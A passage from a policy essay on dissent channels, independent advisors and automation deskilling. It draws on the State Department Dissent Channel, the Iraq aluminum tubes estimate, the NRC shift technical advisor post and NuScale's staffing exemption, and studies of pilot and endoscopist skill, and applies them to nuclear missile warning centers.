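Authors sign their messages, and anyone who reveals their names beyond the senior readers faces discipline. Supervisors may not punish an author, criticize the use of the channel in a performance evaluation, or mark someone down for the views in a message. The inspector general investigates complaints. But the rules do not require the secretary to change the policy or show why the objection is wrong.

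Between 1972 and 2017, the State Department received an average of almost nine Dissent Channel messages a year, with a high of 33 in 1977, according to Berndt and Holzer. The department had about 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees in 2017, so nine messages would be about one for every 2,800 employees. More people take part than these figures suggest, because one message can have many signers. In 2017, about 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's first travel ban.

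Low use of a formal dissent channel might be a good sign. Berndt and Holzer point out that most dissent takes place in meetings and memos, where they think it belongs. An interview with a former deputy head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) offers some support for this. The interview was for *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). He remembered only one use of the agency's own channel, but said that staff began reporting more problems directly to his office after he announced the channel.

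Other diplomats describe a channel that people are afraid to use. One told POGO that it was a "nuclear option". In a 2015 Foreign Service Journal account, a new officer in Mexico asked earlier dissenters how to write a dissent message. One, who had spent many nights staring at his screen before sending his own, replied, "If I were you, I probably wouldn't do it."

### Syria, Kabul and the difficulty of tracing effects

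In June 2016, 51 diplomats sent a message through a formal dissent channel urging the United States to use limited military strikes against the Syrian government to push it toward serious negotiations. After the message leaked, Secretary of State John Kerry met several of the diplomats, and press reports at the time described him as sympathetic, according to POGO. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the administration changed its policy. The channel had worked as designed, since the secretary read the message and took it seriously, but the decision to use force belonged to the president.

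The Kabul cable was more like a warning problem. On July 13, 2021, 23 diplomats at the US embassy warned that the Taliban were advancing quickly and that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left at the end of August. They wanted the State Department to speed up the evacuation of Afghans who had worked with the United States. Kabul fell on August 15, 23 working days later, before even the earliest normal deadline for a reply under the 1998 rules.

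Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told Congress that he had read the cable and replied, and that some of what it recommended was already under way. Berndt and Holzer quote his testimony that he "factored what I read and heard into my thinking and into my actions." The White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans the day after the diplomats sent the cable, which is probably too soon for the cable to have been the reason. Blinken also noted that the diplomats had not predicted a collapse before the troops left. The cable was a better warning than the official plan, but it also overestimated how long the government would last.

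A few dissent messages have had visible results. The Congressional Research Service mentions a 1992 message on Bosnia credited with helping to bring about the Dayton peace agreement, although the agreement came three years later. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes complained that overlapping offices were confusing American policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan. Department leaders then reassessed their approach, according to the award he later received from the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union. More recently, ten officers won an AFSA award for a cable opposing the dismantling of USAID (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026), but the government dismantled the agency anyway.

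The Congressional Research Service concluded from the few public messages that the channel may rarely affect policy. Those messages are a poor sample, because people are most likely to leak a dissent when the subject is controversial and they expect to lose. Berndt and Holzer say that officials often work dissenters' views into discussions, and that some messages have led to reviews or altered timetables. Berndt and Holzer are better placed to know, but they have an interest in the channel's reputation, and the recent messages that would support their claim are still secret. The available evidence shows that officials reliably record dissents and occasionally act on them, but it does not show how often they act.

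### Does a written record discipline later decisions?

Defenders of dissent channels argue that a dissent can matter even if it has no immediate effect. According to Berndt and Holzer, dissents that changed nothing at first have influenced how leaders approached the same problem years later. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) also credits some messages with policy changes that came "immediately or eventually". A written objection also makes it harder for an official to claim that nobody gave a warning, so the official may look more closely at the evidence before overruling the objection.

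This discipline works only if someone outside the office can read the record. In 1975 a House committee subpoenaed a message by Thomas Boyatt, who had criticized American policy before the Turkish invasion of Cyprus. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, persuaded the committee to accept a text that mixed Boyatt's words with other material, so that members could not tell which parts were his. POGO reports that the department released the original to the public more than 30 years later, and only after losing a lawsuit. House members saw the Kabul cable sooner, in 2023, after their committee's chairman subpoenaed it and threatened to hold Blinken in contempt.

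Secrecy can help dissenters be candid. Chas Freeman, a former ambassador, told POGO that people sometimes "won't write the truth if they are afraid it will come out". For nuclear warning, planners could protect candor and still allow oversight by removing names from the records and sending them to an inspector or a small congressional committee at a fixed time.

### The aluminum tubes

Intelligence agencies put some dissents in the same document as the disputed judgment. A National Intelligence Estimate gives the agencies' joint view of an important question, and an agency that disagrees can have its objection printed in the text or a footnote. The decision maker then receives both views without anyone having to file a separate complaint.

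The October 2002 estimate on Iraq tested this arrangement. Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminum tubes, which CIA analysts thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes suited ordinary artillery rockets better. The estimate recorded the view of most agencies that the tubes were compelling evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program, along with two objections:

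- The Energy Department thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, but agreed on other grounds that Iraq was reviving its program.
- The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted both the use of the tubes for centrifuges and the revival of the program.

Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no revived nuclear program and concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets. The dissenters had been right about the tubes. Their objections appeared in the document but did not change its main judgment.

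The public version of the estimate acknowledged that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not name their agencies, so readers could not tell that these specialists included the government's leading centrifuge experts. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council in February 2003, he mentioned the disagreement but still used the tubes as evidence.

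Counting agencies was also misleading. Some agencies in the majority knew little about centrifuges, so the count made the expert objection about the tubes look weaker than it was. Counting objections was misleading too, because the State Department's bureau relied on the Energy Department's specialists for the technical question, and their two objections were close to one expert opinion. Readers needed to know who had examined the tubes and what they had found.

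Defenders of recorded dissent can argue that it helped to change how later estimates were written. Because the objections were in the estimate, Senate investigators could later establish which analysts had been right and why others had discounted them. The investigators' findings contributed to the analytic standards that agencies adopted after 2004, though the dissent had not changed the original decision.

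### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, created a more demanding process, the differing professional opinion program, in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. POGO calls it a resolution mechanism because the NRC must investigate an objection and reach a conclusion, whereas the State Department only has to hear an objection and reply.

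An employee or contractor first tries to settle the matter informally, or explains why not, and then submits the objection. A panel of at least three people reviews it. Where possible, the members come from outside the chains of command involved, and one should come from a list the dissenter supplies. The panel and the parties agree on a summary of the issues so that the panel can't answer a different, easier question. The panel then reads documents, interviews staff and reports to a senior manager, who decides. An employee can appeal that decision to the agency's top career official. The dissenter can stay anonymous by working through a colleague, and can ask the agency to publish the file.

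In 2006 the NRC added a second process, called non-concurrence, for people who object to a decision before it is final.

| | State Department Dissent Channel | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Foreign policy | Draft decisions | Final decisions |
| Average uses a year | Almost 9 (1972–2017) | Almost 15 (2010–18) | A little over 3 (2010–18) |
| Time to an answer | 30–60 working days, by rule | 59 working days, historically | 200–300 days in most cases (2005–13), against a target of 120 |

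The NRC had roughly 3,000 to 4,000 employees in those years, so its two processes together received about one objection for every 200 employees, more than ten times the State Department's rate. Part of the gap may come from the subject matter, since an engineer can show that a calculation is wrong, while two diplomats may agree on every fact and still want different policies. Missile warning is closer to engineering in this respect because whether an attack is under way is a question of fact.

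The NRC's dissent process has changed some decisions. In 2019 an employee objected to the agency's handling of a question about reactor fuel. A manager rejected the objection, but on appeal the agency clarified its policies and thanked the employee for several "important changes". Such results are "not uncommon", according to POGO, which found few comparable successes at other agencies.

The same people often say they were penalized for dissenting. In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported negative consequences, such as losing responsibilities or missing meetings. In a 2013 survey, 75% of respondents who had used non-concurrence said they had received a worse performance rating because of it. These groups were small, people with grievances may have been more likely to respond, and the surveys recorded respondents' beliefs without establishing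 that managers had retaliated. But one in five respondents to a 2015 agency-wide survey also thought they could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and most of them had presumably never used either process.

The American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* reports that the NRC revised both processes in March 2026 and set a target timeline. Congress had told the agency to make the effect of a dissent on its schedules "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), based on discussions with former commissioners and staff, had recommended a similar change. A trivial objection should not hold up a license for a year, but the disagreement is often about how serious a problem is, so a manager who first rates its importance may settle the dispute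 before anyone has reviewed it. In a 2018 survey, most dissenters cared more about whether the processes worked than about how fast they were.

### Retaliation, and the fear of it

Few cases of retaliation at the State Department have been proven, and the penalties in those cases were light. In 1978 a department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia whose messages had criticized that country's government. The board removed poor ratings from Purcell's file, but he had already been pushed into retirement, and the ambassador kept his post for three more years. In the 1990s the inspector general found that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had retaliated against two subordinates. She received a formal reprimand and kept her job. POGO reports that two later complaints, in 2014 and 2015, were not substantiated.

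Diplomats who dissent can have reason to worry about their careers even if nobody openly breaks the rules. The Foreign Service dismisses officers who go too long without promotion, and promotion depends on assignments that colleagues and supervisors influence. A supervisor can leave a dissenter off a list of candidates for an assignment without writing down why.

A new evaluation rule has made it harder to enforce the manual's ban on using a dissent against its author. In July 2025 the State Department began rating officers on "fidelity", which includes "completely aligning oneself and one's team" with current government goals, according to The New Republic's *State Department Unveils Plan to Only Promote Trump Supporters*. The department describes fidelity as upholding the Constitution and the law and carrying out policy loyally. Even if the ban remains in force, a manager could give a dissenter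 a low mark for fidelity without mentioning the dissent.

In October 2026 journalists reported that officials had asked candidates for senior posts how they had voted. The US State Department called the idea an "absurd premise", according to the Hindustan Times article *US State Department rejects report of foreign service officers' loyalty to Trump*. *Trump's political loyalty tests aren't just wrong, they're illegal*, a 2026 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argues that the Foreign Service Act of 1980 forbids such screening and also protects dissenting professional judgments.

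Some diplomats already say that reports from the field have to reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news goes unreported, according to AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026), a survey of active members conducted that August and September. AFSA sent the survey to 6,400 people and about one in six replied, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026). A department adviser dismissed the respondents as "disgruntled employees". The replies don't show how common the problem is, but the reporting they describe resembles the reporting under Project RYaN.

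Intelligence officials have seen colleagues removed after an unwelcome assessment. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's operations in the United States. This contradicted a claim President Trump had used to justify deportations. In May Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.

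In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier, a preliminary agency report had estimated that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while the president said they had destroyed it. Officials cited a loss of confidence in Kruse and gave no details.

The timing does not prove that the assessments caused the removals, but analysts lower down may become more careful anyway. The removed officials led the offices that produced the unwelcome findings, so they were not dissenters within their own organizations. A dissent channel protects someone who disagrees with the official judgment, but not the people responsible for an official judgment that the president dislikes. A warning officer who reports "no attack" to a president who expects one could be in the same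 position.

### Dissent in minutes

None of these processes is fast enough for a missile alarm, where the equivalent would be a separate confidence rating from each duty officer. Each officer would enter a confidence level and a brief reason, as in re-derivation, and the system would send every rating to the conference without letting a commander edit or hold it.

The ratings would work best if officers had to enter one for every possible threat. A diplomat chooses to dissent, and colleagues can treat that choice as disloyal, but an officer who must enter a rating is only doing the job. Most disagreements would concern falling rocket bodies and soon be forgotten. The record would also protect the officer. Petrov said that his superiors later reprimanded him for not filling in his log during the 1983 alarm.

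The dispute over the tubes suggests that the rating given to the conference should include who disagrees and what that person has seen, as in "Radar officer, no: nothing on the radar's own track display". "One officer disagrees" would be as uninformative as "some specialists".

More ratings also mean more mistaken dissents. Suppose five officers each have a 2% chance of wrongly rating a real attack "no", and their errors are independent. At least one would object in about 10% of real attacks (1 − 0.98⁵), so a president who waited after any single objection would often wait wrongly. Two or more would object in only about one real attack in 260. If the alarm is false and each officer has a 60% chance of recognizing that, at least two would object about 91% of the time. The conference should therefore hear all five ratings, and planners could treat two objections very differently from one. These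 figures would not hold if all five officers were reading the same faulty display.

Existing procedures allow part of this. According to Blair, NORAD and STRATCOM can already report different levels of confidence, and officers at different posts can compare what they see over the open voice circuits. But the rating belongs to the command, and no public procedure either gives a duty officer a rating that the commander cannot change or forbids such a rating. The classified procedures could do either.

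A commander could probably start collecting individual ratings within one post right away. Sending them unedited to the conference would require changing its script, and protecting the officers who gave them would require a new rule. In 2019 two members of Congress tried to let service members and Defense Department civilians submit dissenting views on security policy privately, without fear of retribution. POGO reports that the attempt failed, so in 2020 warning center staff still had less formal protection for dissent than junior diplomats.

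## What became of the shift engineer added after Three Mile Island?

A right to disagree helps only if someone on duty notices a reason to disagree. On March 28, 1979, the crew at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania misread their reactor for more than two hours. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. Operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. A gauge also showed a high water level, which they had learned in training to treat as a sign of too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically, and part of the reactor core melted.

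The operators were working the controls and dealing with more than a hundred alarms. Nobody on the shift had the separate job of checking whether the operators' explanation fitted all the readings. One operator later testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing a backup valve, which stopped the leak.

### An engineer with no controls to operate

In July 1979 an NRC task force proposed a new post, the shift technical advisor, in a report known as NUREG-0578. Margaret Doane, then the NRC's executive director for operations, told the commissioners in *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021) that the advisors had been meant to have "no duties or responsibilities for manipulation of controls or command of operations". During an abnormal event they would work out what was happening and advise the shift supervisor on how to stop it or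 limit the damage.

In October 1979, the NRC told every operating plant to have an advisor on duty by January 1, 1980. Each advisor needed a bachelor's degree or equivalent in science or engineering, plus training in accident analysis and in how their plant responded when something went wrong. In a letter to plant owners after NUREG-0578, the NRC gave the advisors two functions, assessing accidents and assessing operating experience. Owners could propose other ways to provide these functions, but the NRC preferred the new post as a short-term solution.

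The advisor was supposed to question the shift supervisor's judgment but had a weak position in the control room. An advisor who disagreed could only try to persuade the supervisor. The supervisor could send the advisor to a technical support center elsewhere on the site or use them as a messenger between there and the control room. One advisor could also serve several reactors.

The job was probably also hard to fill. Plants had two months to find enough engineers to cover every shift, including nights, and the engineers had no command authority and, on most shifts, no accident to diagnose. In April 1981 the NRC sent plants a circular on the advisors' role, which suggests that some plants were still unsure how to use them.

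### One person, two jobs

Within three years of the first advisors starting work, the NRC was considering giving their function to the operators. In December 1982, its outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, endorsed combining the advisor and senior operator roles. In its next letter to the NRC, in August 1983, the committee acknowledged that this was a move away from an advisor "independent of the operations staff" and endorsed it again. The NRC's staff expected the combined role to bring better diagnosis on shift, more exchange between a utility's engineers and its operators, and a more professional operating staff.

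The Commission adopted the idea in October 1985, allowing a plant to keep a separate advisor or give the advisor's duties to one of the senior operators already required on each shift. NRC policy required anyone doing both jobs to qualify for both. The Commission said it preferred the combined role, ideally held by the shift manager. In 1986 the NRC asked plant owners what they intended to do.

The NRC also considered requiring every new senior operator to have a degree. According to its *Issue 134 Rule Degree and Experience Requirement*, the Commission told its staff in January 1986 to prepare such a rule for anyone applying after the start of 1991. By 1989 it had settled for urging utilities to help operators earn degrees.

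The merger allowed the person with engineering knowledge to act on it, but that person was no longer independent. A shift manager with an advisor's training might have been more likely to understand the readings at Three Mile Island. But he would also have been directing the response, and once he had settled on an explanation, nobody else would have had the job of questioning it.

A separate advisor may be the worse choice if the supervisor often ignores the advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an advisor recognizes 60% of the crew's misreadings, while a shift manager with the same training catches 40% of his own. If the supervisor accepts the advice half the time, the advisor corrects only 30% of the misreadings, and the shift manager does better. If the supervisor accepts it 80% of the time, the advisor corrects 48% and is the better choice. The merger therefore made most sense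 at plants where operators ignored their advisors, although those plants could also have tried to give the advisors more authority.

Advisors also took on other work. The NRC's *Issue 175*, a file on shift staffing, records a concern that plants were giving advisors duties during events that could interfere with assessing the accident. In an industry survey it cites, which covered 110 of 113 plant licensees, 93% said they had reviewed their staffing after a 1991 NRC notice. By 2021 many plants also had their advisors check whether equipment met its license conditions, decide which events to report to the NRC, assess risks and review emergency declarations. When an alarm sounds, advisors can put off some of this work, but usually not the review of an emergency declaration.

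All operating American power reactors still had an advisor on shift in 2021, either in a separate post or as a senior operator who also filled the advisor's role. The NRC had introduced the role as an interim measure, but it had lasted more than 40 years.

### Did the advisors improve diagnosis?

There is little evidence on whether the advisor helped. In 1989 the Commission called the advisor "a worthwhile addition to the operating staff" because the post provided an independent assessment, and in 1993 the NRC's staff thought plants still needed it. These regulators were experienced, but they did not support their opinions with measurements. The NRC published a study of experience with the post in 1984, but Doane's history cites no comparison of how well crews diagnosed events with and without an advisor.

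At the same time, plants used simulators more, faced tougher licensing examinations and improved their control room displays. They also adopted symptom-based procedures, which tell operators how to respond to particular readings without first diagnosing the cause. If diagnosis improved after 1980, it would be very hard to say how much of the improvement came from the advisors.

Simulators could answer the question, but researchers would need many runs. Suppose crews alone recognize a misleading instrument in 80% of drills and crews with an advisor recognize it in 90%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 200 drills of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

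The nearest thing to such a comparison came from NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors. The reactor safeguards committee told the NRC that NuScale had used two trained crews on a simulator to test a crew of six that included an advisor. NuScale later ran the same scenarios with three people and no advisor. The smaller crew completed its tasks with an acceptable workload and a good understanding of the plant's condition. This is useful evidence about whether three people can handle the workload, which is what Doane says made the tests challenging. But she does not mention a scenario in which the displays misled the crew, which is when an independent judge would be most valuable.

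### NuScale's case for dropping the post

In 2020 NuScale asked the NRC to approve a control room crew of two senior operators and one reactor operator for up to 12 reactors. Plants using this plan would apply for exemptions from the rules on the usual number of operators and on training advisors. The NRC had to decide whether the public would be about as safe as under the existing rules.

NuScale relied on NUREG-0737, the 1980 NRC document that clarified the original requirement. It allowed plants to stop using advisors once senior operators had better qualifications and control rooms had better displays, but the NRC never defined how much better either had to be. NuScale argued that it met both conditions because operator training had improved across the industry and its own control room followed modern design principles.

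NuScale's plant is also simpler. Automatic systems put each reactor in a safe state and keep it there for at least 72 hours without operators, even if some equipment fails. No operator has to act in any of the accidents the plant must be able to withstand (its design basis). For more severe accidents, NuScale identified only two important operator actions, both simple.

NuScale also wanted to save money, an aim Reuters Events reported in *NuScale targets SMR staff costs below nuclear industry average*. Filling three fewer seats around the clock requires at least 13 fewer employees, before allowing for leave and training.

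The next table shows who or what took over the advisor's work.

| Advisor's work at existing reactors | Arrangement at NuScale |
|---|---|
| Combine readings from several instruments to judge whether the main safety functions are working | Software monitors them continuously and shows the result on dedicated displays |
| Advise on which procedure to follow | The control system directs operators to the procedure |
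| Advise on when to activate the emergency plan | A prominent notification prompts the crew, and the shift manager or control room supervisor decides |
| Oversee the crew's response | The control room supervisor does this, with the second senior operator as backup |
| Supply engineering knowledge when procedures don't cover the situation | Operators rely on their own training and can call engineers who are not on shift |

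NRC staff accepted the plan in 2021, and Doane told the commissioners it was the first approach of its kind. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists the same staffing plan for NuScale's newer design.

Software therefore took over much of the advisor's diagnostic work, and the remaining staff depend on its displays. If it wrongly shows that a safety function is working, the supervisor and the second senior operator could both accept the error, and the control system could direct them to the wrong procedure, which would be a common-mode failure. Doane counts the second senior operator as an independent source of assessment. That operator can catch a slip by the supervisor, but has the same training, works at a reactor operator's station and looks at the same displays.

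A crew also won't always know when to call an outside engineer. NuScale's operators would have plenty of time to ask for help, but the crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours and spent most of it believing the wrong explanation. People who are confident in a wrong explanation don't think they need help, but an advisor on shift can raise a doubt without being asked.

A plant that needs no action from its operators can still be damaged by actions they take. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling started automatically, and the operators cut it back. Doane's paper focuses on what operators would not have to do and has much less on the harm they could cause by misreading the plant.

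If this design's automatic protections work as claimed, the decision is still reasonable, because a misreading would usually do little damage for days. It is much weaker support for the idea that good displays can replace an independent judge at a plant or warning center where a misreading quickly becomes dangerous.

### From an engineer on shift to an engineer on call

Doane expected other companies to follow NuScale and said the NRC would consider each proposal separately. In 2026 the NRC made a looser arrangement part of a general rule. On March 25 the Commission affirmed that rule, Part 53, an optional set of licensing requirements for new commercial reactors, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). It took effect on April 29, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*.

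The rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires each plant's staffing plan to explain how engineering expertise will be "available" to the crew on duty, whatever state the plant is in. The expert must know how the plant operates and have a suitable qualification, such as an engineering degree. The expert helps the crew in situations that its procedures and training do not cover.

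That wording leaves room for an engineer on call somewhere else. An earlier version of the guidance for reviewers, in the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53*, referred to using available expertise "in lieu of a dedicated shift technical advisor". The later guidance describes the requirement for expertise without that comparison. The rule does not start with a required advisor post, so a company can now design a staffing plan without explaining why it has removed one.

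Part 53 shares the weakness of NuScale's plan, since the crew must recognize that its situation is unfamiliar. A plant could reduce this risk by requiring a call whenever certain readings disagree, whether or not the crew thinks it needs advice.

The rule is stricter about what may replace human action. The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides plants into "self-reliant-mitigation" and "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facilities. Operators at the self-reliant plants get a simpler license because safety does not depend on what they do. To qualify, a plant can rely on equipment that is safe by its physical nature or has engineered protection against human mistakes.

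One member of the public suggested adding "digital software/controls" to that list. The NRC (2026) refused in its replies to comments on the rule, because the addition would not ensure sufficiently robust protection against human error. The NRC will therefore accept less human involvement where a plant's physical design limits the harm, but software alone does not qualify a plant for the simpler licenses.

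More changes may follow. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, the NRC is revising its regulations as a whole under a presidential order, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, said when Part 53 came out that the agency was also working on a licensing framework for microreactors. The advisor's role at existing plants could also come up for review, although neither announcement proposes removing it.

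### A warning advisor

NuScale's strongest arguments do not apply to tactical warning. Engineers can build a reactor that stays safe for three days without operators, but no one can lengthen a missile's flight. A crew that must make its first report within three minutes has no time to brief an expert by telephone. The closest military equivalent of a reactor that tolerates mistakes is a nuclear force that can survive an attack, under a president who does not plan to launch on warning.

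On-call experts could be more useful for strategic warning, where analysts have hours or days. Analysts should have to call them once an assessment reaches a set level, such as a 10% chance that an adversary is preparing to attack, so that the call does not depend on analysts recognizing their own mistake.

A warning center could still copy the original idea of having someone judge the situation without any operating duties. In June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to assess the warning while getting bomber crews to their planes. A warning advisor would have no forces to alert, conference to run or messages to send. From the first minute of an alarm, the advisor would examine the direct sensor data, ask whether a test was running, redo the assessment and send the conference an unedited confidence rating. This work could happen alongside the crew's without delaying the first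 report.

Staffing one advisor per shift would take at least five people, compared with at least 13 for a parallel cell of three. But an advisor in the same room hears the crew talking and is likely to adopt its mistakes, so the advisor should sit apart until the first rating is in. The crew's commander also should not be able to assign the advisor other work during an alarm, the way a reactor's shift supervisor could.

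Managers would soon be tempted to merge the post with another. At the 1979–80 rate of about two possible threats a week, an advisor who spent ten minutes on each would be needed for only 0.2% of the time on duty. The rest of the time, the advisor might look like a skilled analyst with nothing to do.

The NRC's original design partly addressed this, since its advisors were also supposed to study operating experience. A warning advisor could review past false alarms and take random readings of live data between alerts, stopping as soon as an alarm began. If a center had to combine the post with another, it should choose one whose duties stop during an alarm. Giving the role to the crew's commander, the preferred arrangement for reactors under the 1985 policy, would leave the commander checking their own judgment.

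Commanders should also decide at the start what evidence would justify removing the advisor. The NRC promised that its advisors could be removed when training and displays improved, but it set no standard for that improvement, and 40 years later a company could argue that it had met the condition. A center could instead require drills in which the software is wrong, and keep the advisor until crews without one recognized the errors as often as crews with one.

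## Can people keep skills that the machine normally exercises?

A warning advisor, a parallel cell and a crew that re-derives its assessments all require people who can read sensor data without the software. A center could probably find some at first among officers who learned the work before software did most of it, but their replacements will have learned it with the software running.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of process plants see operators as unreliable, automate whatever they can, and leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Operators then mostly watch the machine and take over when it fails. The machine tends to fail in unusual situations, so the person taking over needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need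 the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument built on other people's studies. It covers three abilities that fade for different reasons:

- Manual control fades without use. A practiced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots, and then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections.
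- Diagnosis depends on knowing how the process behaves. People build that knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. They forget much of what they hear in a classroom.
- Readiness to intervene depends on attention and on knowing the current state of the plant. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Even highly motivated people cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour, and making them keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

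A warning crew has little to control by hand, apart from finding the right display quickly. It depends much more on diagnosis and readiness.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

Pilots are the best-studied group. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two still practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off.

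The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Without either aid, they strayed off course once in 48 assignments during the arrival, although they missed 15% of assigned speeds and 10% of assigned altitudes. They had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Most still remembered how to operate the old navigation equipment, but they had stopped checking where they were and what came next.

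The researchers also secretly disabled the alerts that warn of instrument failures, then made three instruments fail.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| One heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

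Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones. All five who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. A warning officer could similarly suspect an alarm and still not look at the direct sensor data.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that flew without automation, so their experiment cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost. An earlier study they cite is better evidence of loss. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. Afterwards the pilots still handled the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and at other mental skills.

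Pilots' hand-flying skills may also be weaker than the 747 results suggest. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) cites a Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots who flew on basic instruments alone. They needed a score of 4 out of 5 to meet the official standard, but averaged between 2.4 and 3.2, depending on the maneuver. Casner and colleagues counted only fairly large errors, so a pilot could perform acceptably in their experiment and still fall below that standard.

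The 747 pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, and 5% when it was not. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors and came close to stalling more often. This could mean that inattention weakens skills, or that weaker pilots find it harder to stay focused. A sample of 16 pilots is too small to settle which.

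Air France Flight 447 shows how quickly these weaknesses can combine. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed probes over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognized the stall. The aircraft crashed less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

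### Advice, rules and what they achieved

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, began by encouraging them to let pilots fly by hand more often, in a safety alert issued in January 2013. Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation* reports that the FAA updated the alert in 2017.

The inspector general's auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines to see what had followed the first alert. Two of them discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to use "the highest level of automation" and to fly by hand only in low-threat environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. Only two of the nine airlines analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide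 data to confirm it. The FAA therefore could not tell whether its advice had changed anything.

The FAA also issued a binding rule in November 2013, but gave airlines until 2019 to comply. The rule requires pilots to practice flying by hand in a simulator, including slow flight, stalls, arrivals and departures, and the loss of reliable airspeed readings. The FAA told the auditors that the rule met their recommendation for a standard on manual skills, but the auditors replied that the agency had not explained how it knew the training would be sufficient.

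Tests measure manual skill poorly if people can use the automation during them. One pilot who conducted official evaluations told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes. Practice can also be too predictable. In the 747 experiment, pilots who had at least sometimes practiced puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The auditors cite a 2013 NASA study that also found that responses pilots rehearse in scripted training may not carry over to real flights.

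The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's real skill. It suggests unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director. It also encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand on ordinary flights, but advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. The document describes itself as guidance without the force of law, so an airline can ignore this advice as long as it meets the 2013 rule.

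Nuclear power has relied more on requirements. US regulations require every licensed reactor operator to complete a continuing requalification program, with a written exam at least every two years and an operating test every year, normally on a simulator. The operating tests commonly include equipment that fails to start automatically. Plant owners give most of the tests and the NRC inspects the programs, so the NRC can find out when each operator last passed. In 2016, the FAA could not do the same for hand-flying. It is harder to tell how much skill the tests preserve, because there is no group of untested licensed operators for comparison.

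### When the endoscopists' AI was off

More recent evidence comes from doctors using AI that resembles warning software more closely than an autopilot does. In a colonoscopy, the doctor searches live video of the bowel for small growths, and the AI draws a box around anything suspicious. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare unassisted procedures from before and after the doctors began using it.

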